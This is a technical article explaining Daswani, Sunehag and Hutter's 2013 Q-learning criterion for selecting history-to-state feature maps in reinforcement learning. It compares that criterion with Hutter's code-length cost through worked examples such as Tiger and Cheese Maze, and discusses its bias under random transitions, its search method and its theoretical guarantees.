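# Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter's Q-learning criterion for history-based reinforcement learning

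## The problem: turning a history into a state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Standard algorithms assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment at every step. In many problems the agent sees only part of that state, and past observations hold information that the present one lacks. History-based methods let the agent build its own notion of state from what it has seen and done. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, proposed choosing between candidate notions of state by running Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, on each one and measuring the algorithm's errors.

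The three researchers, all at the Australian National University (ANU), presented the paper at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning (ACML). It revises a framework called ΦMDP or feature reinforcement learning, a practical, scaled-down relative of Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent AIXI. Hutter first sketched the framework in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) and worked it out in full in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009). Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter built and tested the first agent based on it in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011), and Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter surveyed its first five years in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

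The new criterion also forms one part of Daswani's ANU thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*. Another part extends the framework to problems that need long memory. A third deals with a circularity in very large environments, where an agent needs a good representation to explore systematically and needs systematic exploration to find a good representation. Daswani avoids this by giving the agent an oracle during training that supplies the value of any action in any state. The agent learns to approximate those values, and Daswani tested the method on Atari games.

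### Q-learning and its need for states

Agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, then takes an action $a_t$. The history is everything up to the moment of choice:

$$h_t = o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots o_{t-1} r_{t-1} a_{t-1}\, o_t r_t$$

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that assigns an action to each history. The easy case is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so the policy can ignore everything earlier. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an example, since the current board position is enough to choose a move.

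In an MDP, the agent tries to get a high return, the sum $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, and the optimal Q-value assumes the best possible behaviour. An agent that has the optimal Q-values needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

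Q-learning estimates these values from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it forms a target, the reward just received plus the discounted best entry for the next state:

$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1}, b)$$

The temporal-difference error $\Delta_t$ is this target minus the current entry $Q(s_t, a_t)$. Q-learning then moves the entry a fraction of the way towards the target:

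$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha \Delta_t$$

In an example with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the current entry is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the best entry in the next state is 6. The error is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, and the entry rises to 5 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 5.14. The update uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it, so Q-learning can learn the optimal policy while the agent follows a different, exploratory one. The estimates converge to the optimal values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

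That last condition rules out using raw histories as states. Each history is one cycle longer than the one before, so none occurs twice. Every update would change an entry that the agent never uses again, and the "best next value" in the formula would always come from a row still at its starting values.

Using only the latest observation fails for the opposite reason. In Tiger, a small test problem that Daswani and colleagues use, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and lets it hear the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After a single listen, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the first two listens agree, the probability of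 being right rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward to about +6.7. The right action therefore differs between the two cases, even though the latest observation is the same.

### Feature maps and suffix trees

A feature map φ turns each history into one of a limited number of states, $s_t = \varphi(h_t)$. The agent then runs an ordinary MDP algorithm on those states. Hutter gives several examples of maps that lose nothing important. One keeps the last two positions of a moving body in classical physics, which together give its velocity, and another keeps the tally of outcomes so far in a clinical trial. The map that keeps the whole history also loses nothing, but its states never repeat.

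Most work on ΦMDP uses suffix trees, whose states are recent observation sequences of varying length. The first level of the tree branches on the latest observation, the second on the one before it, and so on. Each leaf is a state, named by the string of labels from the leaf back to the root, so the oldest observation comes first. To find the current state, the agent reads its history backwards from the latest observation, following the matching branches until it reaches a leaf.

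Tiger has three observations: L and R for a tiger heard on the left or right, and O for an opened door. The best tree that Daswani and colleagues' agent found has seven leaves: LL, RL, OL, LR, RR, OR and O. A history that ends in O, R, R maps to state RR. Any history that ends in O maps to state O, which is sensible because an opened door ends the episode. Tiger has three actions, so the Q-table has 21 entries.

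Such a tree grows by splitting leaves. The root alone is a single state with no memory, and splitting it gives L, R and O. Splitting L replaces it with LL, RL and OL, one child for each possible observation, and splitting R in the same way completes the seven states. Splitting O too would replace it with LO, RO and OO, making nine. Merging a full set of sibling leaves reverses a split. The agent cannot add just the one child it needs, and this becomes a problem when observations are rich. With 16-bit observations, a single split can produce 65,536 children.

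A map can be useful without being exact, and even the seven-leaf tree assigns the same state to some histories that imply different probabilities. After L, R, R, the report of "left" cancels one report of "right", and the probability is back at 0.85. After O, R, R, nothing cancels and the probability is higher, but the state is RR in both cases.

Some trees have a worse defect, which is that the current state and the next observation do not determine the next state. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a binary tree with leaves 0, 001, 101 and 11. If the agent is in state 0 and then observes 1, the next state is 001 or 101, depending on the observation before the 0, which state 0 does not record. The Tiger tree does not have this defect, and Nguyen and colleagues searched only trees without it.

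Long memory is hard for any tree of this kind, because a path to a cue from twenty steps ago must include everything seen since. *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes trees whose branches can loop back to earlier nodes. Their agent did better than methods built on LSTM, a neural network designed to retain information over time, on TMaze, a task that requires long memory. This work is the long-memory part of Daswani's thesis.

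### The code-length cost

With many possible maps, the agent needs a score computed from the history it has. Hutter took the score from data compression. A map is good if the states and rewards that it produces have a short description:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\varphi \mid h_n) = \mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(\varphi)$$

Here CL is code length in bits. For a sequence of $n$ independent draws from $m$ symbols it is

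$$\mathrm{CL} = n H + \frac{m-1}{2} \log_2 n$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the observed frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol. The second part pays for writing down the frequencies themselves. A sample of size $n$ fixes a frequency only to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so half of $\log_2 n$ bits for each is precision enough. A hundred tosses of a fair coin cost about 103 bits; a hundred that come up 90 to 10 cost about 50.

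For the state term, Hutter collects the sequence of states that followed each state-action pair. In an MDP these are independent draws, so the formula applies to each sequence separately. The term is large when the next state is hard to predict, and also when there are many states, because each state adds frequencies that must be written down. The reward term does the same for the rewards that followed each combination of state, action and next state, and it is large when the map lumps together situations with different rewards. The third term, which Hutter's 2008 version lacked, is the length of a description of the map. It selects the simplest of several maps that agree on the history so far, and in practice it is small enough to leave out.

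Hutter's own example shows the first two terms pulling against each other. Observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1. There is only one action, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidate maps keep the last $k$ observations. His formulas give these costs, in bits, for a history of 1,000 steps:

| Observations kept | States | State term | Reward term | Total |
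|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,463 | 238 | 3,701 |

Two observations determine the reward, and the map that keeps two observations has the shortest total code length. A map with no memory has no states to encode, but the rewards then look like random draws from four values. A map that keeps five observations also predicts the reward perfectly, but it is too large for the agent to learn from its experience. The agent visits each of the 32 states only about 31 times and has to estimate a separate set of transition frequencies for each. Which map has the shortest code also depends on the length of the history. After 20 steps, the map with no memory still has a slightly shorter code than the two-observation map, at 46 bits against 48.

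### Why the 2013 paper replaced it

Hutter wanted the agent to model only the parts of its observations that matter for reward, but Daswani and colleagues point out that suffix trees prevent this. If a tree has at least one split, each of its states ends in the latest observation, so the sequence of states determines the sequence of observations. A code for the states therefore also encodes every observation, relevant or not, and the cost function becomes a penalised likelihood of the full observation sequence.

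In a made-up example, an agent sees a fair coin and a lamp at each step, and its reward equals the coin's current face. The lamp repeats the pattern off, off, on, on and has no bearing on what the agent should do. A tree that keeps one observation has four states and predicts the reward perfectly, but it can't predict the lamp, which adds one bit per step to the state term. A tree that keeps two observations has 16 states and predicts the lamp exactly. Over 2,000 steps, by the same formulas as in the table, the old cost is about 4,070 bits for the four-state map and about 2,890 for the 16-state map. The larger map has the lower cost only because it predicts the irrelevant lamp. In their 2014 survey, Daswani and colleagues warn that the old cost requires predicting features that are irrelevant to the value, and that the resulting maps could be much larger than necessary.

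Hutter had the opposite worry, that the bits used to encode states would penalise large state spaces too heavily, since the agent cares about rewards and states are only a means to them. Both problems can arise because the cost includes encoding the states. Having to encode frequencies for each extra state favours maps that are too small, while predictable but useless observations favour maps that are too large. Hutter proposed a second cost that averages over all possible state sequences and encodes only the rewards, but he left open whether it was the right criterion.

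Nguyen and colleagues kept the original terms but multiplied the state term by a weight α (not the learning rate) and the reward term by 1 − α, choosing a small α so that reward prediction dominates. A second weight, β, reduces the penalty for writing down frequencies, which otherwise outweighs the other terms when data are scarce. Reweighting helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the lamp example, the four-state map wins only when α is below about 0.03, and that threshold keeps falling as the history grows. Nguyen's later ANU thesis, *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, examines the cost functions on a range of toy examples, in theory and by experiment, and also reports "some issues" with the original ones.

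The other reason for a new cost was scale. When there are too many states for a table, agents usually use function approximation, which estimates a Q-value as, for example, a weighted sum of features of the history. The code-length cost does not extend easily to this case, because it relies on counts of how often each state followed each other state under each action, and a weighted sum has no such states to count. A network of interacting variables can describe the environment compactly, but finding the best network is NP-complete in general, and the agent would have to repeat the search for every map it considers. According to the 2014 survey, however, an agent with a model can extract more from the same data and can plan.

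Hutter noted in 2009 that actions depend on discounted sums of rewards, so one might encode less than the individual rewards. He dropped the idea because the algorithms he used to learn and explore needed each reward exactly. Q-learning avoids this requirement because it works directly on estimates of the discounted sum and needs no model. The 2013 criterion scores a map by the squared temporal-difference errors that remain after Q-learning has run on it, plus a penalty for the map's size.

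## Scoring a candidate map by its Q-learning error

For a history of $n$ steps, Daswani and colleagues define the Q-learning cost of a map φ as

$$\mathrm{Cost}_{QL}(\varphi) = \min_{Q}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta_t^2 \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,|S|\,|A|\,\log_2 n$$

The errors $\Delta_t$ are the temporal-difference errors on the states that φ produces, $|S|$ is the number of those states, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and the constant β sets the weight of the penalty. A lower score is better. The sum grows in proportion to the length of the history unless the errors vanish, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that length, so a small map scores better early on and a more accurate one can score better later.

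To compute the cost, the agent uses φ to turn its whole history into a sequence of states. It then runs Q-learning over that sequence, several times if necessary, until the Q-values settle. With the Q-values fixed, it goes through the sequence once more, adds up the squared errors, halves the sum and adds the penalty. For a single fixed map, the penalty is constant and the procedure reduces to ordinary Q-learning.

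The penalty counts the entries in the Q-table, so it is a form of ℓ0 regularisation, which penalises the number of parameters. Many related methods use an ℓ1 penalty instead, which sums the parameters' absolute values and is easier to optimise. Daswani and colleagues have to search through maps one at a time anyway, so using a count makes the search no harder.

### The cost as a code length

Like Hutter's original cost, the new one has a reading in bits. Rearranging the definition of the error gives

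$$r_{t+1} = Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b) + \Delta_t$$

so the Q-values amount to a prediction of each reward, and the error is what the prediction missed. (The paper leaves out the γ when it states this prediction, but the error formula requires it.) If the misses follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², encoding a reward takes $\Delta_t^2/(2\sigma^2 \ln 2)$ bits plus a constant that is the same for every map. The penalty pays for writing down the Q-values at half of $\log_2 n$ bits each, the precision that Hutter had argued for. Multiplying the whole code length by $\sigma^2 \ln 2$ turns it into the Q-learning cost with β = σ² ln 2, or about 0.69σ². The constant β therefore expresses how much noise the user expects in the errors.

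This code is incomplete because predicting a reward uses the state that follows it. A receiver would need the state sequence in advance, and the criterion doesn't count the bits needed to send it. Leaving them out means the agent doesn't have to predict irrelevant observations, but it also causes a problem when transitions are random.

### A small memory task

An invented task illustrates the two terms. Each episode has two steps. The agent first sees a cue, L or R with equal probability, and then a junction, J. There are two actions, and they matter only at the junction, where the action that matches the cue gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The agent has so far acted at random.

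A map that remembers only the last observation has three states, L, R and J. At the junction each action pays off half the time, so both Q-values settle at 1/2 and every error there is +1/2 or −1/2. The step from cue to junction has no error. Half the squared error comes to 1/8 per episode. Splitting J by the previous observation gives five states: L, R, LJ, RJ and JJ, the last of which never occurs. The reward now follows from the state and action, and the errors vanish. With β = 1, the costs are:

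| Episodes | Steps | Three states: error + penalty | Five states: error + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 8 + 21 = 29 | 0 + 35 = 35 |
| 128 | 256 | 16 + 24 = 40 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| 256 | 512 | 32 + 27 = 59 | 0 + 45 = 45 |

The maps tie at 128 episodes. Before that the agent does without the memory, and afterwards it keeps it.

The tie depends on the units of reward. If the matching action gives a reward of 10 instead of 1, errors grow tenfold and squared errors a hundredfold. The three-state map's loss is then 12.5 per episode, and the five-state map has the lower cost after a single typical episode. If the reward is 0.1, the two costs become equal only after about 25,000 episodes. To keep the original balance, β must be multiplied by the square of the reward's scaling factor, which makes it 100 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The old cost doesn't depend on the size of rewards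 because it encodes them as symbols. Daswani and colleagues set β separately for each of their test problems.

The Q-learning cost does better on the lamp example from the previous section, where the code-length cost preferred the 16-state map to the four-state one only because the larger map predicts the irrelevant lamp. Assuming that Q-learning has converged, the error term is 250 over 2,000 steps for both maps, because the coming rewards depend on coin flips that no map can predict. With one action and β = 1, the penalties are 22 for the four-state map and 88 for the 16-state map, so the four-state map has the lower total cost, 272 against 338. A map with no memory has a still lower cost, about 255. It is the right choice here because the agent has already received the reward for the current coin face, and that face has no bearing on the next reward.

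### What random transitions do to the squared error

In the memory task the next state never came as a surprise within an episode. When it does, the squared error includes something besides the inaccuracy of the Q-values. Daswani and colleagues give the split for a map whose states form an MDP. For each state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2 \mid s,a] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid s,a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) \mid s,a\big)$$

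and the long-run cost per step is half the average of this over the states and actions, weighted by how often each occurs. The average error $\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid s,a]$ is the Bellman error. It is zero everywhere only if the Q-values are optimal. The variance is the spread of the target around its own average. The paper treats this second term as useful, on the grounds that a smaller variance means a state representation with better predictive information.

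A standard example shows the difficulty. From state A, a fair coin leads to B or C. B then pays 1, C pays 0, and the episode ends. There is one action and no discounting, so the true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. The table compares them with the values that minimise the squared error, and with a map that merges B and C into one state:

| Q-values | A | B | C | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Total per episode |
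|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Minimising values | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| B and C merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The true values have twice the squared error of a set of wrong ones. In the code-length reading, the true values predict a reward of 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 on the step from A to B, but the reward on that step is always 0. Moving the values of B and C closer together reduces the squared error on the first step by more than it adds to the second.

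The formula uses the minimising Q-values, but Q-learning converges to the true ones. Daswani and colleagues write that, for a table, the Q-learning solution is trivially identical to minimising the Bellman error. That is correct, but their formula minimises the Bellman error and the variance together, and the variance also depends on the Q-values. The criterion therefore has two versions, the exact minimum in the formula and the converged error that the algorithm computes, and they can select different maps. The merged and separate maps have the same converged error, so that version selects the merged map for its smaller penalty. With β = 1, the exact minimum selects the separate map after about 55 episodes.

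Merging is harmless in that example because the agent has nothing to decide. When the agent does have a decision, the converged error can select the worse map. Suppose that in B action x gives a reward of 10 and action y gives 0, while in C action x gives 0 and action y gives 1. An agent that tells B from C can earn an average of 5.5 per episode, while one that merges them can earn only 5, by always choosing x. If the agent has explored by choosing x and y equally often, the converged squared error per episode is 20.25 for the separate map and about 12.6 for the merged one. The separate map also has a larger penalty because it has more states, so it scores worse at every history length. Its Q-values are exactly right, and all of its error comes from the coin flip that determines whether the agent reaches B, worth 10, or C, worth 1. Hutter's cost does not favour the separate map either, since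 encoding the coin flip takes one bit per episode under both maps.

The exact minimum gives the right result for this variant, with an error of 6.75 for the separate map, but fails on the lamp example. The Q-values that minimize the error are lower in every state where the coin shows 1, and this drop in value offsets part of the reward that arrives with that state. A map that remembers earlier flips can spread the offset over more steps. With γ = 0.9, the 16-state map still scores worse after 2,000 steps (189 against 160) but better after 5,000 (352 against 370). The agent would then choose a map that remembers old coin flips, which have no bearing on any future reward.

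### Bellman error as a way to choose

Researchers now face the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where they must choose among several finished Q-functions using only a fixed set of recorded experience. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, trace the difficulty to a 1995 paper by Baird. An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error needs two independent samples of the next state from the same state and action, and ordinary experience supplies only one. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, prove that even with unlimited data the average squared temporal-difference error exceeds the squared Bellman error by exactly the variance term. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the problem disappears when transitions are deterministic.

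Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, call squared temporal-difference error "generally unsuitable for comparing candidates" when transitions are random, because its variance term differs between candidates. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) cites two earlier experimental studies, by Tang and Wiens and by Paine and colleagues, in which choosing the Q-function with the smallest temporal-difference error worked badly.

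Q-learning avoids this problem because each update treats its target as fixed. Zitovsky and colleagues make the same point about fitted Q-iteration, a batch relative of Q-learning. While the target stays fixed, its noise adds the same amount to every candidate's error, so it cannot change which candidate is best. The noise makes a comparison of final errors misleading only when each Q-function supplies its own targets, as happens when the 2013 criterion compares maps.

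Subtracting the variance is not enough to repair the criterion. Once Q-learning has converged on a table, the average error for each state and action is zero under any map, including both the three-state and five-state maps in the memory task. The remaining error is all variance, so subtracting it would leave only the penalty in the cost. A useful correction has to average the target given everything the agent could know from its history, including what the candidate map discards. At the junction, an agent that knows the cue can predict whether the reward will be 1 or 0, so the three-state map's value of 1/2 is wrong by 1/2 each time. By this measure, the five-state map and the separate maps in both coin-flip examples have no error, while the merged maps still have errors of 1/4 and 12.6. In the lamp example every map has zero error, so the penalty correctly selects the one with no memory.

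Zitovsky and colleagues estimate such averages by regression. For each candidate Q-function, their method, Supervised Bellman Validation, trains a model to predict the target from the state and action, then measures how far the Q-function is from the model's predictions on held-out data. The regression averages out the noise in the next state. The method did well on problems that included Atari games, where some competing methods did no better than chance. Their candidates all use the same full state. A history-based agent would have to predict the target from the history itself, which never repeats, so the regression would need a good representation of history, which is what the agent is trying to find.

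Liu and colleagues avoid the extra regression with a method called LSTD-Tournament. For every pair of candidates, including each candidate paired with itself, they multiply the first candidate's temporal-difference error by the second's Q-value for the same state and action, then average the products. Because they never square the error, its noise averages out to zero. A candidate's score is the largest absolute value among the averages for its error, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the first coin-flip example, the separate map scores 0. The merged map's errors are +1/2 in B and −1/2 in C, which cancel when weighted by its own values but not when weighted by the separate map's values of 1 and 0. The merged map therefore scores 1/4 per episode, and the method selects the separate map.

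Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply by the difference between two candidates' Q-values and subtract a penalty that depends on the size of that difference. Their guarantees hold even if none of the candidates is correct. On the simulated robot Hopper, their method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament. Both methods measure how well a Q-function describes a given policy, whereas the 2013 cost is for the optimal policy, so its target differs.

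*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that a low Bellman error, even when measured accurately, need not mean accurate values. One reason is that errors of the same sign cancel between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If every Q-value is too high by 1 and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01. Another reason is missing data. On a finite set of experience from a different policy, methods that directly minimised the Bellman error brought it close to zero while their Q-values were far from the truth. Zitovsky and colleagues give a guarantee, but it requires the data to cover every state and action, and it weakens as γ approaches 1.

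### Before rewards vary

The Q-learning cost also cannot distinguish between maps by their error until the agent has received different rewards. If every reward so far is zero, setting all Q-values to zero gives zero error on any map, so the penalty selects the map with a single state. A constant reward has the same effect. For example, an agent in Tiger that has only listened has received −1 at every step. If its Q-values start at zero, Q-learning converges to −1 for listening and leaves the values of the untried doors at 0, so the error is −1 + 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = 0 in every state of every tree.

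A few rewards are not enough for a split to lower the cost. The error term of a single-state map is at most half the sum of the squared rewards, which is the error when all Q-values are zero. With two actions, three possible observations and β = 1, splitting the root of a suffix tree after 1,000 steps adds about 20 to the penalty. If the only nonzero rewards are 1s, the agent must therefore receive at least 40 of them before any split can lower the cost.

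The code-length cost is also lowest for a single state when rewards are constant, because there are then no rewards to encode. But it ranks larger maps by how well they predict observations, so an agent choosing among them can learn something from experience without reward. The Q-learning cost ranks them only by size. If the agent must remember something to reach its first reward, the Q-learning cost gives it no reason to start remembering. This is an extreme case of a circularity Daswani describes in his thesis, in which exploring well and having a good representation depend on each other.

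## Running the agent: search, small tests and guarantees

The cost scores one map on one history, so the agent also has to search for maps and gather more experience. It alternates between the two. In Daswani and colleagues' small tests, the agent starts with an initial map and 200 random actions. It searches for a map with a lower cost on the history so far, runs Q-learning over the whole history using that map, and follows the resulting policy for an epoch of 100 steps. It then searches again using the longer history. In most of the tests, the agent also explores during the first 50 epochs, with an exploration rate of 0.1.

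### Searching by simulated annealing

There are too many maps to score them all, so the agent changes its map in small steps. From a suffix tree it can move to any tree that it gets by splitting one leaf or merging one full set of siblings. It picks such a neighbour φ′ at random, computes its cost, and moves there with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{\left(\mathrm{Cost}(\varphi)-\mathrm{Cost}(\varphi')\right)/T}\right)$$

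The agent therefore always accepts a map with a lower criterion value and sometimes accepts one with a higher value. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, which makes the agent less likely to accept a higher value. In the memory task of the previous section, the criterion value after 256 episodes is 59 for the three-state map and 45 for the five-state map. The agent always accepts the change from three states to five, and accepts the reverse change with probability 0.25 at a temperature of 10 and below one in a million at a temperature of 1.

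Accepting worse maps matters because a useful memory may take several splits to build. Suppose the agent in the memory task walks through a blank corridor between the cue and the junction. Splitting the junction state by the previous observation adds states without reducing the error, because that observation is always the corridor. Only a further split lets the state depend on the cue. A search that accepted only improvements would never make the first split.

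In the small tests, each search tried only 10 or 20 candidates, with a starting temperature between 4,000 and 7,000 and an exponential cooling rate of 0.05. If the temperature after $t$ candidates is $4{,}000\,e^{-0.05t}$, as is usual for such a schedule, it is still about 2,400 at the tenth. The agent would then accept a map whose cost is 100 higher about 96% of the time. On Tiger, differences in cost can run to thousands, because opening the wrong door gives a reward of −100 and the cost squares the error. Where the differences are smaller, the search is close to a random walk, and it selects a map mostly by keeping a record of the lowest-cost one it has tried.

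### Learning from the data of earlier policies

The agent scores every candidate map on the same history, which it collected under a series of policies based on other maps. An on-policy method would give the wrong answer here because it estimates the value of the policy that produced the data. An agent that acts at random in Tiger usually opens a random door soon after listening, so under that policy a listen is worth about −46. Q-learning is off-policy, so its estimates do not depend on what the agent did next, and the agent can still learn from the early random data that listening is worthwhile. In their 2014 survey, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter describe the criterion as designed for this situation, in which the behaviour policy may be changing.

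Once the agent has chosen a map, any off-policy method could learn the final policy. Daswani and colleagues use Q-learning for this step too, so that the agent acts on the same kind of values it used to score the map.

### Replacing the table with a weighted sum

The version with a table is hQL. FAhQL, the version with function approximation, replaces the table with a weighted sum of features, $Q(h,a) \approx \xi(h,a)^{\top} w$. Here ξ lists the $k$ features of a history and action, and $w$ holds one weight for each. The cost keeps its form:

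$$\mathrm{Cost}_{QL}(\xi) = \min_{w}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_b \xi(h_{t+1},b)^{\top}w - \xi(h_t,a_t)^{\top}w\Big)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,k\log_2 n$$

The search now adds or removes one feature at a time. On small problems the features come from an event selector. Each feature equals 1 if a particular observation occurred at a particular position in the past, and 0 otherwise. The best selector found for Tiger has five features, three for whether the latest observation was L, R or O, and two for whether the one before it was L or R. Each of the three actions has its own weight for each feature, so there are 15 parameters, compared with 21 for the seven-leaf tree.

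The saving works because the value of opening a door depends linearly on the probability that the tiger is behind it. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 after two reports of "left", 0.5 after one report of each side, and 0.03 after two reports of "right". These values are evenly spaced, so one weight per report can reproduce them exactly. The same weights give about 0.73 after a single report of "left", instead of the correct 0.85, but this is harmless because the agent should listen again in either case. Sums fail when the meaning of one observation depends on another. If an action gives a reward of 1 when the last two coin flips match and 0 when they differ, a four-leaf tree represents the reward exactly, while the best sum of single-flip features always predicts 1/2.

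An event selector still has to match whole observations, which is impractical when each has 16 bits. The bit selector tests one bit of one past observation instead. Over the last four observations there are only 128 such tests, which made the method usable on Pocman, a partially observable version of Pac-Man.

Q-learning can diverge when situations share weights, a risk that a table does not have. Suppose one feature is on in situation 1, another in situation 2, and both in situation 3, which follows either of the others. All rewards are zero, and both weights for some action start at 1, so the action's value is 1 in the first two situations and 2 in the third. With γ = 0.99, the target for situations 1 and 2 is 1.98, so Q-learning raises both weights, which raises the value in situation 3 and hence the target. At a learning rate of 0.01, both weights pass 10,000 within 1,000 rounds. Trying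 the action in situation 3 would correct the weights, but the recorded history may contain few such trials, because an earlier policy preferred another action there.

Daswani and colleagues acknowledge that Q-learning may fail to converge here, and that any solution it finds differs from the minimum of the Bellman error. They mention an alternative, Greedy-GQ, but its convergence guarantee requires a fixed behaviour policy, and their agent's policy is not fixed. They kept standard Q-learning, and it did not diverge on their problems.

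### Tiger and Cheese Maze

Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter compared hQL and FAhQL with the original ΦMDP agent, running each experiment 30 times for 100 epochs. The ΦMDP agent uses the code-length cost, plans with a model and searches by simulated annealing. Nguyen and colleagues had instead used parallel tempering, a related method that runs several searches at different temperatures and exchanges maps between them.

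In Cheese Maze the agent starts on a random square and looks for the cheese. It sees only a number for its square, and several squares share a number. A valid move gives −1, hitting a wall −10 and eating the cheese +10. The table gives the number of parameters and the tuned penalty weight β for the two new agents:

| Agent | Tiger: parameters | Tiger: β | Cheese Maze: parameters | Cheese Maze: β |
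|---|---|---|---|---|
| hQL | 21 | 1.5 | 64 at best | 0.02 |
| FAhQL | usually 15–18, sometimes 24 | 1 | generally 36 | 0.02 |

On Tiger, all three agents performed about equally well, and the ΦMDP agent also settled on 21 parameters. On Cheese Maze, hQL converged fastest, and the ΦMDP agent converged only in the last few epochs. The new criterion's clear win came on the problem where moves have predictable results, so the bias from random transitions, described in the previous section, should matter least there.

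Daswani and colleagues plot their Tiger results against a policy they call optimal, which listens until the last two reports agree and then opens the other door. This policy earns about 0.67 per step. An agent that counts reports, and opens a door only when one side leads by two, earns about 1.08. The difference comes from sequences such as L, R, R, where the last two reports agree but the evidence is no better than after a single report. An agent that reaches the plotted line is therefore making good use of a two-observation memory, but it has not solved Tiger.

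Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter tuned their constants, including β, "mildly" for each problem, using short runs. They noticed that the best β seemed to depend on how random the environment was. Such a link is expected if the cost is read as a code length, because β is then about 0.69 times the variance of the errors. However, the tuned values do not fit this formula. On Tiger, β = 1.5 would imply a variance of about 2, but the reward for opening the safer door has a variance of about 350 even after the first two reports agree.

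Some of the reward curves drop suddenly, as hQL's does on Tiger around epoch 20. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter attribute these drops to changes of map. The agent relearns its Q-values from the whole history whenever it changes map, but that history may contain few examples of the actions it now needs to compare. If the agent has always taken the same action in some state and then splits that state in two, it has little evidence about the alternatives in either new state. It then acts on poor estimates until new experience corrects them.

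### What the consistency argument covers

The 2013 paper sketches an argument that the agent will eventually choose a map with the smallest possible error. The argument follows the theory that Sunehag and Hutter developed for the code-length cost in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (2010). That paper focuses on predicting sequences and only briefly discusses an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

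Suppose that under each map the frequency of every combination of state, action, next state and reward settles down as the history grows. The smallest average squared error for map φ then converges to

$$\Gamma_\varphi = \min_Q\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

If the class of maps is finite and the penalty grows more slowly than $n$, the penalty per step shrinks to zero, and from some point on only maps with the smallest Γ can have the lowest cost. The logarithmic penalty grows slowly enough. The result also requires the frequencies to converge, but the agent keeps changing its policy, and Daswani and colleagues say they cannot guarantee convergence. They consider an analysis for finite histories more meaningful than this asymptotic result, and leave it to future work.

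The conclusion is weak even where the conditions hold. Splitting a state never raises the exact minimum, since the new states can keep the old state's values. The largest tree in a nested family therefore always has the smallest Γ, and the argument does not rule out choosing it. The argument also applies to the exact minimum rather than the converged error that the algorithm computes, and it assumes that the search finds the map in the class that minimizes the criterion.

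### When states need not be Markov

A different line of theory asks which maps would be good enough if the agent had them. The original ΦMDP programme looked for maps whose states form an MDP. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that this is more than the agent needs. His main condition is that any two histories $h$ and $\tilde h$ in the same state have nearly equal optimal Q-values for every action:

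$$|Q^*(h,a) - Q^*(\tilde h,a)| \le \varepsilon$$

One can then build an ordinary MDP on the states by averaging, with any weights, the transition probabilities of the histories in each state. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the best policy for this MDP loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value in the original environment, and so loses nothing when ε is zero.

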